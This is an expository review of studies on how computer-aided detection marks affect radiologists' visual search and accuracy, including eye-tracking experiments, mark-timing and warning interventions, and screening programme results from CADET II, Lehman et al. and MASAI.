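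### Untrained observers and artificial targets

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eyes of 47 people with no training in the task as they searched for targets hidden in visual noise, a random pattern of light and dark. Some observers had the help of an artificial CAD system and others did not. The system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, which were shapes that observers could mistake for targets.

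The team ran two experiments that differed in what the marks were useful for. In one, the marks mainly indicated where a target might be. Observers with marks found significantly more targets overall, but they missed unmarked targets significantly more often than observers without marks missed equivalent ones. Because the targets were equivalent, difficulty cannot explain the extra misses. This is the most direct evidence of narrowing in the eye-tracking research.

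Drew told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the benefit on marked targets and the cost on unmarked ones roughly balanced, so that CAD brought no net benefit. With three marked targets for every unmarked one, such a balance implies that detection of unmarked targets fell by about three times as many percentage points as detection of marked targets rose:

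0.75 × gain on marked targets ≈ 0.25 × loss on unmarked targets

In the other experiment, the marks mainly helped observers classify what they had found. Here they had no significant benefit and caused no significant loss on unmarked targets.

Eye movements showed that observers with marks covered significantly less of the image in both experiments, but they clearly missed more unmarked targets only in the experiment about finding targets. Lower coverage is therefore not enough to establish harm. One plausible explanation is that cutting a search short does the most damage when targets are hard to find. If targets are easy to find but hard to tell from distractors, people may notice most of them even in a shorter search and make their mistakes later. But each experiment had only about two dozen observers, so the second could have been too small to detect a modest loss.

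The observers were also not radiologists, who know which parts of an image they can skip. In random noise, a skipped part is as likely to hold a target as any other. Nothing serious depended on the result either.

### Polyps in a film of the colon

Trained readers did better with marks in an experiment on CT colonography, a bowel scan that software can turn into a fly-through film of the colon. Readers watch the film for polyps, growths that may become cancerous. Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, used 15 films, each with one polyp, and made versions of each with and without a CAD mark. Their 42 readers, 17 of them experienced, identified the polyp in 87% of viewings with CAD and 74% without. Their eyes also reached the polyp sooner with CAD.

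None of the films had a second polyp that the software had left unmarked, so the experiment measured how much a mark helps people find the polyp it points to, but not whether it makes them miss others. Much of the search was also fixed in advance, because each part of the colon passed across the screen whether or not the reader would have chosen to look there, whereas a mammogram reader or a code reviewer has to decide where to look and when to stop.

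### Radiologists with a modern mammography system

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. Each read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it.

The AI system, Transpara, gave every suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. The highest score determined the woman's risk category, from low to very high, which appeared as soon as the radiologist opened the case. The marks appeared only when the radiologist pressed a button.

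| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Healthy women not recalled | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

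The radiologists also rated their suspicion on a sliding scale. The team used these ratings to estimate the probability that a radiologist would give a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy woman. This probability rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it, a significant improvement.

The radiologists became more accurate while covering about a seventh less of the breast. They spent the same time on each case but more of it on the cancers. They did not look at the cancers any sooner, perhaps because many began with their usual search and asked for the marks later. Once the marks were visible, the radiologists covered 4.7% of the breast, compared with 7.5% before. That drop is weak evidence that the marks narrowed their search, since by then they had already looked around the image and had less reason to search it again.

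When marks are available on request, people could also search less carefully before seeing them because they know help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, designed an experiment to test this.

### Did the narrower search cost any cancers?

If AI marks drew radiologists' eyes away from the rest of the image, the radiologists should have missed more cancers without looking at them. They missed 165 cancers in 900 readings without AI and 115 with it. Gommers and colleagues counted a cancer as looked at if the gaze came within 3 degrees of its edge. They classed a miss as a failure of recognition if the radiologist looked at the cancer for less than one second, and as a wrong decision if the look lasted longer.

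The reported percentages imply that misses in which the reader never looked at the spot fell from about 21 to 10, recognition failures from about 50 to 24, and wrong decisions from about 94 to 81. The share of each type did not change significantly. Still, a narrower search should cause more misses of the first type, and those became rarer, which is good evidence against a large loss in this test.

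But the AI made almost no errors that could have caused such a loss. It put none of the 75 cancers in the low-risk category and only four in the intermediate one. Radiologists recalled the women with these four cancers in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 with it, according to a doctoral thesis that includes the study (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*).

One woman accounts for that whole difference. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI and four with it, so recalls of the other three women must have risen from 14 to 15. Her case suggests that a mild score can discourage recall, but four cancers are too few to estimate narrowing.

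The results for individual radiologists are also inconclusive. Four of the 12 found fewer cancers with AI, and all four covered less of the breast. But those four also had the largest gains in specificity, so they may simply have become less willing to recall women. With AI, one of them found 62 cancers instead of 68 but correctly passed 68 healthy women instead of 61. The radiologist whose coverage fell most, from 16.3% to 11.1%, found 67 cancers with AI and 57 without it.

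AI also changed how the radiologists divided their time between women. They spent 20.1 seconds on a low-risk case, down from 25.1 without AI, and 47.2 seconds on a medium-high-risk case, up from 36.7. No cancer was in the low-risk category, so the faster readings did no harm here, and the radiologists correctly passed more of the healthy women in it. In ordinary screening, most cases would be low-risk, and if the AI put a cancer among them, the radiologist would spend less time on it than without AI.

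Gommers and colleagues see the change as a gain in efficiency but warn that lower coverage could make readers miss cancers the AI has not detected. A later experiment in the thesis seems to justify that concern. Nine radiologists read a set that deliberately included cases the AI had scored badly, and AI support lowered their accuracy on those cases.

### Chest X-rays that readers searched more widely

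Marks do not always reduce coverage. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to look for lung nodules and larger masses on 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed one such lesion and 60 showed none. The researchers drew boxes on the images to simulate an AI system and told the radiologists that its sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. Boxes correctly marked 96 of the lesions. Of the other 24, 12 were on images with no box and 12 were on images with a box in the wrong place.

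On the correctly marked images, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes than without them. The radiologists also looked at each image for 4.9 seconds longer on average and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues interpret this to mean that the radiologists found the lesion quickly and then checked thoroughly.

The team measured coverage differently from Gommers and colleagues. They divided the lungs into small squares and counted every square that fell on the path of the gaze or within a margin around it. Typical coverage was between 47% and 86%. Because the methods differ, the two studies can be compared only on the direction of the change in coverage, not on whether these radiologists searched more thoroughly than the Dutch ones.

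The main gaze analysis also covered only images with correct boxes. A reader who searches widely after confirming a marked lesion may behave differently when no box appears. The detection results suggest that at least one of the three did. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| Radiologist | Marked lesions found without boxes (of 96) | With boxes | Unmarked lesions found without boxes (of 24) | With boxes |
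|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 80 | 14 | 17 |
| 2 | 79 | 95 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 61 | 82 | 11 | 13 |

With boxes, the second radiologist found 16 more of the marked lesions and 14 fewer of the unmarked ones. This radiologist's overall sensitivity rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.8%, even though they missed almost all of the unmarked lesions. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with boxes, so an average of the three would not describe any of them well.

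The second radiologist seems to have treated the boxes as answers. When a box appeared on a healthy person's X-ray, this reader was right in only 2 of 12 cases, compared with 7 of the same 12 without boxes. With boxes, this reader typically spent about five seconds per image, while the others spent 13 to 15. Yet on correctly marked images, even this radiologist looked at slightly more of the lungs with boxes than without. A reader can therefore look at slightly more of an image when the marks are right and still do badly when they are wrong.

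### The second session was always the narrower one

The Dutch and Japanese results seem to contradict each other, but the order of the sessions could explain both more simply. In the Dutch experiment, everyone read without AI first and then with it. In the Japanese one, everyone read with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. In both, the radiologists looked at less of each image in the second session.

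Readers may search a set of images less widely the second time, because they have seen the images before, even if they do not consciously remember them, or because they are used to the task. Marks would then appear to narrow the search if the marked session came second, and to widen it if the marked session came first.

This cannot explain everything, because the radiologists in the Dutch experiment were no quicker in the second session and spent more time looking at the cancers. The marks probably did redirect attention. But neither team varied the order of the sessions, so neither experiment can show how much of the change in coverage came from the marks. Drew and colleagues avoided this problem by having different people read the images with and without marks.

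The eye-movement data from Taib and colleagues have the same problem, because their readers also worked with AI only in the second session. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a fall of about 6%, while their median sensitivity on these cancers fell by nearly half.

The small change in fixation rate does not seem enough to explain so large a loss. The rate also doesn't show where readers looked. They could have stopped looking at the part of the breast that held the cancer while making almost as many fixations elsewhere. Or they could have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how often readers looked at each missed cancer with and without AI.

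Fixation length is not much help either. Fixations were about 0.02 seconds shorter with AI, but published accounts differ on which cases showed this. In their conference abstract, Taib and colleagues report it for healthy women's images on which the AI gave a false alarm. AuntMinnie, covering the later journal article, reports it for cancers the AI missed, but even if that is right, the change is tiny.

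Readers also spent longer on cases with four or more marks (a median of 34 seconds) than on cases with no visible marks (25 seconds), according to AuntMinnie. Part of the difference may be because images with many marks are harder to read even without the marks.

### Faults the software does not look for

In these experiments, the unmarked faults were of the same kind as the marked ones. In clinics and software projects, reviewers also face faults that a given machine was never designed to find. Software that marks lung nodules will not mark a broken rib on the same X-ray, and a code checker built to find security holes may not mark an error in a price calculation.

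Readers who know that the machine doesn't detect fractures have no reason to be reassured when it leaves a broken rib unmarked. They might still miss the fracture, either because checking the marked nodules takes time or because finding a nodule makes them less likely to notice other abnormalities (satisfaction of search).

The Japanese radiologists could not have shown such an effect, because they were told to assess only the lungs and no image contained more than one lesion. A test would need images with a second abnormality of a different kind, such as a rib fracture, and the same or comparable readers would have to search them with and without marks on the nodules. Recording the readers' eye movements would help show whether those who missed the fracture never looked at the rib or looked and saw nothing wrong.

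## Showing marks later, on request or with a warning

If marks change how people search, designers can try to limit the harm by changing when the marks appear or what people believe about them. Psychologists have tested several such changes, mostly on students who had never read a mammogram. Students have time to work through thousands of images in which cancer is rare, and few radiologists do. But experienced radiologists may react differently to the same marks.

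### Rare cancers, with and without marks

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, pasted pictures of tumours into real mammograms of healthy breasts and taught untrained volunteers to recognise the tumours. Each experiment had 24 participants, who pressed one key if they saw a tumour and another if they did not. Some groups saw a red box on some of the images, while others never saw a mark. The researchers told the groups with boxes that the box would probably contain the tumour if there was one, but that it could be in the wrong place or missing.

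In the sessions most like screening, 2% of the images contained cancer. For the groups with marks, the box was on the cancer in 60% of these images, somewhere else in 20%, and absent in 20%. Some groups looked for a single cancer they had learned to recognise, while others looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign.

| Type of cancer image | Missed when looking for one known cancer | Missed when looking for several masses |
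|---|---|---|
| Any, in groups that never saw marks | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Correct mark | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Mark in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No mark | 25.8% | 16.3% |

When people were looking for one known cancer, those with marks missed unmarked cancers two and a half times as often as those without marks, a statistically significant difference. The loss from misplaced marks was only 4.6 points, which could be due to chance. Across all three kinds of image, people with marks missed 11.5% of the cancers, and the aid brought no net benefit.

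However, the two groups differed in more than the marks. The researchers recruited them separately, and the group with marks viewed 5,000 images at this low rate of cancer, while the other group viewed 1,000. Boredom could explain some of the extra misses.

When people looked for several masses, those who saw marks no longer missed more unmarked cancers than those who didn't. They missed slightly fewer, but they were also much more willing to report a mass. They reported one on 32% of healthy unmarked images, compared with 13% for the group that never saw marks. People who report masses more often will miss fewer real ones even if they search no better.

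When half the images contained a mass, the result was reversed. A group with marks missed 14.6% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 8.5% for people who never saw marks. Kunar and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on the machine, and several of their comparisons support this. But whether marks increased or reduced misses, and by how much, depended on the task.

Misplaced marks also made people worse at classifying the cancers they noticed. In the experiment with several masses, participants who noticed a cancerous mass then had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. They classified it correctly about 60% of the time when the mark was elsewhere on the image, compared with 72% when the mark was on the cancer and 74% when there was no mark. They may have assumed the machine would have marked anything dangerous.

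### Marks on request

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether changing the timing of marks could reduce these losses. Each of her two experiments had 20 participants with no training in reading mammograms, who judged 1,000 images in one session with marks visible from the start and 1,000 in another with marks shown differently. Half did the sessions in the opposite order, so practice could not favour one method, as it could in the Dutch and Japanese eye-tracking studies. Cancers appeared in 10% of images, and the shares of correct, misplaced and missing marks were the same as before.

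In the first experiment, the alternative was to show marks only on request. Participants gave an answer without marks and then chose whether to see them. They asked for marks on only 34% of images, and did not ask significantly more often when the image contained a cancer.

People missed more cancers when marks were optional than when marks appeared at once (32% against 26%), but they also raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). The extra misses came mainly from cancers that the machine had marked correctly, because people often chose not to look at the mark. The miss rate did not differ significantly between the two conditions for cancers that the machine had marked in the wrong place or not marked at all.

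How often people ask for marks may depend on whether they are rewarded for good results. Kunar describes a 2020 experiment by Drew, Guthrie and Reback in which participants searched for a letter T among Ls and could click on an area to see the machine's recommendation. Showing marks only on request reduced the harm from the machine's errors. But participants earned points for good results, which gave them a reason to consult the machine.

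### Marks after a first answer

In Kunar's second experiment, participants again answered first without marks, but then always saw the marks and gave a final answer. The US Food and Drug Administration required this order, called second-reader use, in clinics. Participants missed 21% of cancers this way, compared with 29% when marks appeared from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms.

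The improvement came from images with misplaced marks. A misplaced mark can draw attention away from the cancer if it appears at once, but not if the person has already searched the image. Kunar prefers another explanation, that participants took a late mark as a sign that they had missed something and changed their answer to "cancer". This would have counted as a success even if they had never seen the cancer, because they didn't have to say where it was. But then late marks on healthy images should also have produced more false alarms, and they did not.

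Correct marks helped less when they came late. Participants missed 11% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when marks appeared from the start. They may have been reluctant to change their first answer even after seeing a box around the cancer. They also spent little time reconsidering, taking about half a second on average for the second answer after 1.25 seconds for the first.

Trained readers reject correct marks too. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers of chest X-rays dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks (17%). Most of the nodules they dismissed were hard to see.

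Showing marks later therefore helps with some cancers and hurts with others, so the net result depends on how often the machine is right. Judging roughly from the overall figures, misses on cancers with a misplaced mark or none fell from about 41% to 26% if Kunar gave the three types of cancer image equal weight, or from about 64% to 36% if she weighted them by number. In the first case, the net gain across all 100 cancers was only about 3 points rather than 8, because 60 had correct marks and people did slightly worse on those.

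Suppose the machine marks 90% of cancers correctly and people react the same way. Showing the marks late would raise misses on those cancers by 5 percentage points, adding 4.5 misses per 100 cancers. It would prevent between 1.5 and 3 misses among the other 10, for a net increase of about 1.5 to 3 misses per 100 cancers. Kunar recommends late marks as the default for all clinics, but her results support this only for a machine that fails about as often as hers did.

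Late marks also did not clearly help with cancers that had no mark at all, as the difference in misses between the two conditions was not significant. People may have searched less carefully at first because they knew that marks would follow, or they may have found a cancer and changed their minds when no mark appeared. The closest case in code review is a bug that the machine missed in a pull request with no marks.

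### Does a safety net weaken the first search?

The main argument against second-reader use is that people may search less thoroughly if they expect the machine to catch whatever they miss, which Du-Crow and colleagues call a safety-net effect. They tested for it by asking 52 non-experts to look for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, a possible sign of breast cancer, in 100 artificial images. Each person searched the images once without marks and once in a session where marks appeared after a first search. The team could track the eye movements of 48 participants.

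In the session with marks, participants covered significantly less of the image during the first search, before any marks appeared, than they did when no marks were coming. Yet they found about as many of the unmarked targets as in the session without marks, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). They found significantly more of the marked targets.

The experiment supports the claim that expecting marks narrows the first search, but there is no evidence that this made people miss more unmarked targets. They may have made up for it when they looked again, or the areas they skipped may have held few targets that they would have recognised. A small increase in misses is also possible. Experts might skip different areas, and the images were artificial, so the result does not establish what happens in a clinic.

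Kunar argues that her results count against a safety-net effect, because people missed less when they searched before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared immediately. But all her participants worked with marks in both sessions, so her experiment could not show whether their first search was as thorough as that of someone who expected no help. The Du-Crow experiment included that comparison.

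A weaker first search can also distort estimates of CAD's benefit. Researchers often measure that benefit by comparing a reader's answers before and after the marks appear. If the reader searched less thoroughly at first because marks were coming, the benefit will look larger than it is. The fair baseline is a separate session in which no marks ever appear. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, a study of colon scans, reports that experienced readers found 57.5% of patients with polyps unaided and 64.4% with marks as a second reader, while specificity fell from 91% to 89%. The gain in detection may be overstated if the unaided figure came from a first search by readers who expected marks.

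People may also rush through the first search without really looking. In the first of Kunar's two experiments, about 14% of answers came in under 0.2 seconds, too fast to have examined a mammogram, and she discarded them. She also excluded one participant who had answered this quickly more than 80% of the time when marks were available on request. In the second experiment, she encouraged people to take their time, and very few answers were that fast. Students paid to look at 1,000 images have less reason to be careful than a radiologist, but Strigini and colleagues foresaw this kind of lapse.

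The case for an unaided first search is good when the machine often marks the wrong places and someone can check that reviewers actually search before seeing the marks. It is weaker when the machine is usually right, because reviewers then lose some of the benefit of correct marks. The same applies to the advice to show programmers an AI review only after they have done their own.

### Warning people about the machine

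A warning is easier to add than a change in procedure. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. Half first read a message about the benefits of CAD, and the other half read one about its drawbacks. The marks appeared at the same time as the image.

In the first experiment, one group read a mild warning that the marks were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The other group read that marks greatly helped people find cancers. The groups did not differ significantly in misses or false alarms.

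The second warning was much stronger. It said that people rely on the marks instead of searching properly and that the marks are often wrong. It ended, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them." The other group read that the marks had accurately predicted where cancers were, along with instructions to use them. Half the images contained a cancer.

This time, the warned group missed fewer of the cancers that had a mark in the wrong place. The groups' averages differed by 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the warned group would do better on these cancers than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 69% of the time. The warned group also raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a mark, by 0.72 standard deviations. Both effects were barely statistically significant.

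Correct marks still helped the group that had been told to ignore the marks, and the groups missed about the same share of correctly marked cancers. The warned group evidently could not ignore the marks completely, and it still did worse when they were wrong than when they were right. Kunar and Watson attribute this to the way a bright box captures attention.

The third experiment repeated the strong warning with cancers in only 10% of images. The warning did not significantly reduce misses of any kind, but it reduced false alarms on healthy images with a mark by 0.96 standard deviations. Warned participants were less willing overall to report a cancer, which would lower false alarms even if they searched no better. In screening, where cancers are rarer still, such a warning might therefore spare some healthy women further tests without helping readers find more cancers.

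These experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from the warning. The other group had read praise for the marks and an instruction to use them, which may have made them rely on the marks more. A third group with a neutral message would have separated the two effects. The experiments also cannot show whether warned participants missed more unmarked cancers than they would have unaided, because no group worked without marks.

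The strong warning also did not significantly reduce misses on cancers with no mark, even when half the images contained a cancer. Warned participants seem to have become better at discounting wrong marks, but they took no extra time to look for cancers the machine had not marked (they spent 1.6 seconds per image on average, against 1.7 in the other group). Telling readers to ignore the marks would also make little sense in a clinic that had bought the software to help them.

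### Asking about one spot

Another approach is to show a mark only where the reader has already found something suspicious. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), Samulski, Hupse and colleagues built a workstation on which readers could click on a spot in a mammogram. If the software had detected something there, it displayed an outline and a score for how likely the spot was to be cancer. Otherwise, nothing appeared. Readers could not display all the marks at once.

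This design cannot serve CAD's original purpose of alerting readers to cancers they have overlooked, but it prevents marks elsewhere on the image from distracting them. The team thought this trade-off was worthwhile because they believed readers misjudge cancers more often than they overlook them.

Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms tested the system. They judged 120 cases, including 40 cancers that readers had missed at screening, both with and without it. While wrongly recalling no more than 10% of healthy women, they correctly located an average of 25.1% of cancers without the system and 34.8% with it, a significant gain. Reading time hardly changed.

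The radiologists gained less than the non-radiologists. Their average rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, while the non-radiologists' average rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. One of the four radiologists did worse with the system. With so few people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

Readers never saw about half of the software's false marks, because they did not click on those spots. On average, they also neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 regions where the software had correctly detected a cancer. Ordinary marks might have drawn their attention to these.

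Readers could also dismiss a real cancer because nothing appears when they click on it. The software missed seven of the 40 cancers, but the overall results combine these with the 33 it detected, so they do not show whether readers did worse on the seven.

Samulski and colleagues also tried using the software without showing readers its output. They averaged the software's suspicion scores with the scores that readers had given the same spots when working alone. This raised the share of cancers found from 25.1% to 32.9%, not significantly different from the result with the interactive system. For the four radiologists, the average was 32.7%, slightly higher than when they could consult the software themselves. Marks that readers never see cannot narrow their search. But the calculation gave a software score of zero to any finding the software had not marked, so a missing mark still lowered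 a real cancer's combined score.

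## Results of screening programmes that use computer-aided detection

If marks make readers miss unmarked cancers in ordinary clinics, screening programmes should find fewer of those cancers once they introduce the software. But programmes usually publish total numbers of cancers found at screening, women recalled, and cancers diagnosed later. These totals don't separate marked from unmarked cancers, so a gain on one kind can hide a loss on the other. They do avoid the main weakness of the reader experiments, because they come from real patients and from readers who know that nearly every woman is healthy.

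### How a programme learns what it missed

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Programmes count these cancers by linking their records to cancer registries. A programme's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, interval cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, and their rate is a key measure of a programme's quality.

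Some interval cancers show no sign on the earlier mammogram, so they are not readers' mistakes. The count also depends on how long researchers follow the women. An American study with one year of follow-up will report fewer interval cancers than a Swedish one with two, so counts can be reliably compared only within a study.

Interval cancers also matter here because software leaves many of them unmarked, as *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* found for older CAD.

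### American clinics before and after CAD

Joshua Fenton and his team published an early study of CAD in everyday use in 2007. As AuntMinnie (2008) summarises it, CAD produced more false positives, reduced diagnostic accuracy and had no significant effect on sensitivity. The team had collected records from 43 American mammography facilities for 1998 to 2002. Seven of them introduced CAD during that time, with these results:

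| Measure | Before CAD | After CAD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | <0.001 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | <0.001 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 0.32 |
| Cancers still confined to the milk ducts, found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.09 |

The last two rows show that readers found more cancers confined to the ducts and fewer invasive cancers after CAD was introduced. Cancers confined to the ducts often appear as specks of calcium, which CAD marks well, while it marks invasive cancers less reliably. But the women screened with CAD also had fewer invasive cancers to find, 103 in 31,186 mammograms compared with 326 in 84,900 before. The published rates imply that readers found about 78% of the invasive cancers before CAD and 80% after it, so the change in the type of cancer found is no evidence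 that they overlooked more of the unmarked ones.

The study is also not good evidence that the marks didn't make radiologists miss unmarked cancers. Only 156 women at these facilities had cancer after CAD was introduced. If the software left a fifth of those cancers unmarked, the study had only about 31 in which to detect the effect. Fenton's team estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity well.

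The facilities had also chosen to buy the software. Before buying it, they recalled 10.1% of women, compared with 11.2% at the facilities that never bought it. Comparing a facility with its own past removes lasting differences like this, but not the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. A second study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), again found more recalls and no increase in sensitivity, according to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

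### One reader with CAD against two without

CADET II, a British trial led by Fiona Gilbert, recruited 31,057 women at three English screening centres. For most of them, one reader judged the mammogram with CAD and two others judged it in the usual way. Comparing both methods on the same women avoided the problem of self-selected clinics and patients.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and a single reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. Both methods found 170 of the cancers, so 29 were found only by the two readers and 28 only by the single reader with CAD. Gilbert's team acknowledged that the sensitivities, both about 87%, were too high because the 227 cancers did not include interval cancers.

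The trial did not test a single reader working without CAD, so it gives no value for b₀, the share of unmarked cancers such a reader would find. AuntMinnie gives 4% to 14% as the usual gain from a second reader. On that basis, a single unaided reader would have found roughly 175 to 191 of the 227 cancers, and CAD added a net 7 to 23. A net gain of 15, for example, could mean that readers using CAD found 15 more marked cancers and just as many unmarked ones, or 20 more marked cancers and five fewer unmarked ones.

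*Mammographic Features of Breast Cancers at Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection* (2010), a follow-up study, came closer to the question by sorting the cancers by appearance. It reports that CAD correctly marked all the cancers that appeared as calcium specks, 87% of those that appeared as masses, and only 50% of those that appeared as distortions of the breast tissue. Double reading led to the recall of more of these distortions than single reading with CAD did, while the two methods did about equally well on masses and calcium specks.

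Readers with CAD did worst on distortions, the type of cancer that the software most often left unmarked, which is the pattern narrowing would produce. But one reader can also easily overlook a distortion that a second would catch, with or without software. Distortions made up only 6% of the cancers, or about 14 cases. The mix of cancer types implies that CAD marked about 88% of the 227 cancers and left about 28 unmarked, so even if readers had missed many of those, the total number detected would barely have changed.

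### The same radiologists with and without CAD

The most worrying result for CAD came from a much larger American study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The 271 radiologists in the study read 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, using CAD for about 496,000 of them.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
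|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity, the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Across all radiologists, none of these differences was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds ratio for an interval cancer was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.50, a range that includes both a modest benefit and a substantial harm.

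In the last row, by contrast, the 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time were less sensitive when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.29 to 0.97). If sensitivity starts at 89.6%, that odds ratio lowers it to 82%. The ends of the interval give 71% and 89%, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing.

Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD rules out the possibility that weaker readers were the ones using it, but the women in the two sets of readings may still have differed. The typical radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of mammograms, and the readings without it often came from another clinic where the same radiologist also worked. Lehman and colleagues say that radiologists might have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, and they advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

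In the full study, 73% of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had been screened about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the others. Frequent screening leaves fewer large, obvious cancers to find. In Fenton's data, sensitivity was 77% for women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% for those screened 21 to 27 months earlier. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, but they could not adjust for differences that were not recorded. Breast density, which makes cancers harder to see, was missing for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD and 14% of those read with it.

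Arithmetic also casts doubt on narrowing as an explanation for the whole difference. Suppose CAD marked 80% of cancers and did not change how often readers found them. To lower total sensitivity by 6.3 points, it would have to lower detection of the other 20% by more than 31 points. If CAD marked 88%, as CADET II suggests, detection of unmarked cancers would have to fall by more than 50 points, and by even more if CAD helped readers find the marked ones. Taib and colleagues recorded a fall of 32 points, but in a test they had deliberately filled with the machine's errors. CAD may have made radiologists stricter about both marked and unmarked spots, or the women screened with and without CAD may have differed. Either seems more likely than a loss of that size on unmarked cancers alone.

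Lehman and colleagues take narrowing seriously as an explanation. They cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible cancer abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. Lehman and colleagues could not test this explanation because their own records did not show where the marks were.

Software companies face the same difficulty if they compare teams that use an AI reviewer with teams that don't. Teams may switch the tool on for their riskiest changes, and more bugs will then get through review in the code it checks, even if the tool does no harm.

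### A randomised trial of modern AI

Random assignment is the best protection against these differences. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

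The AI, Transpara version 1.7, gave each woman's mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read. MASAI therefore added AI support and removed the second reader for women with scores of 1 to 9.

This arrangement appeals to screening programmes because they are short of readers. Germany also requires two independent radiologists to read each mammogram, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that each radiologist may interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports a 44% reduction in reading work in MASAI.

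The early results were encouraging but uncertain. Among the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it (p = 0.052). Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the final counts:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
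| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but HealthDay (2026) gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore did not prove that AI prevents interval cancers, although several news reports say that AI reduced them by 12%. The researchers had designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and they found that AI was not.

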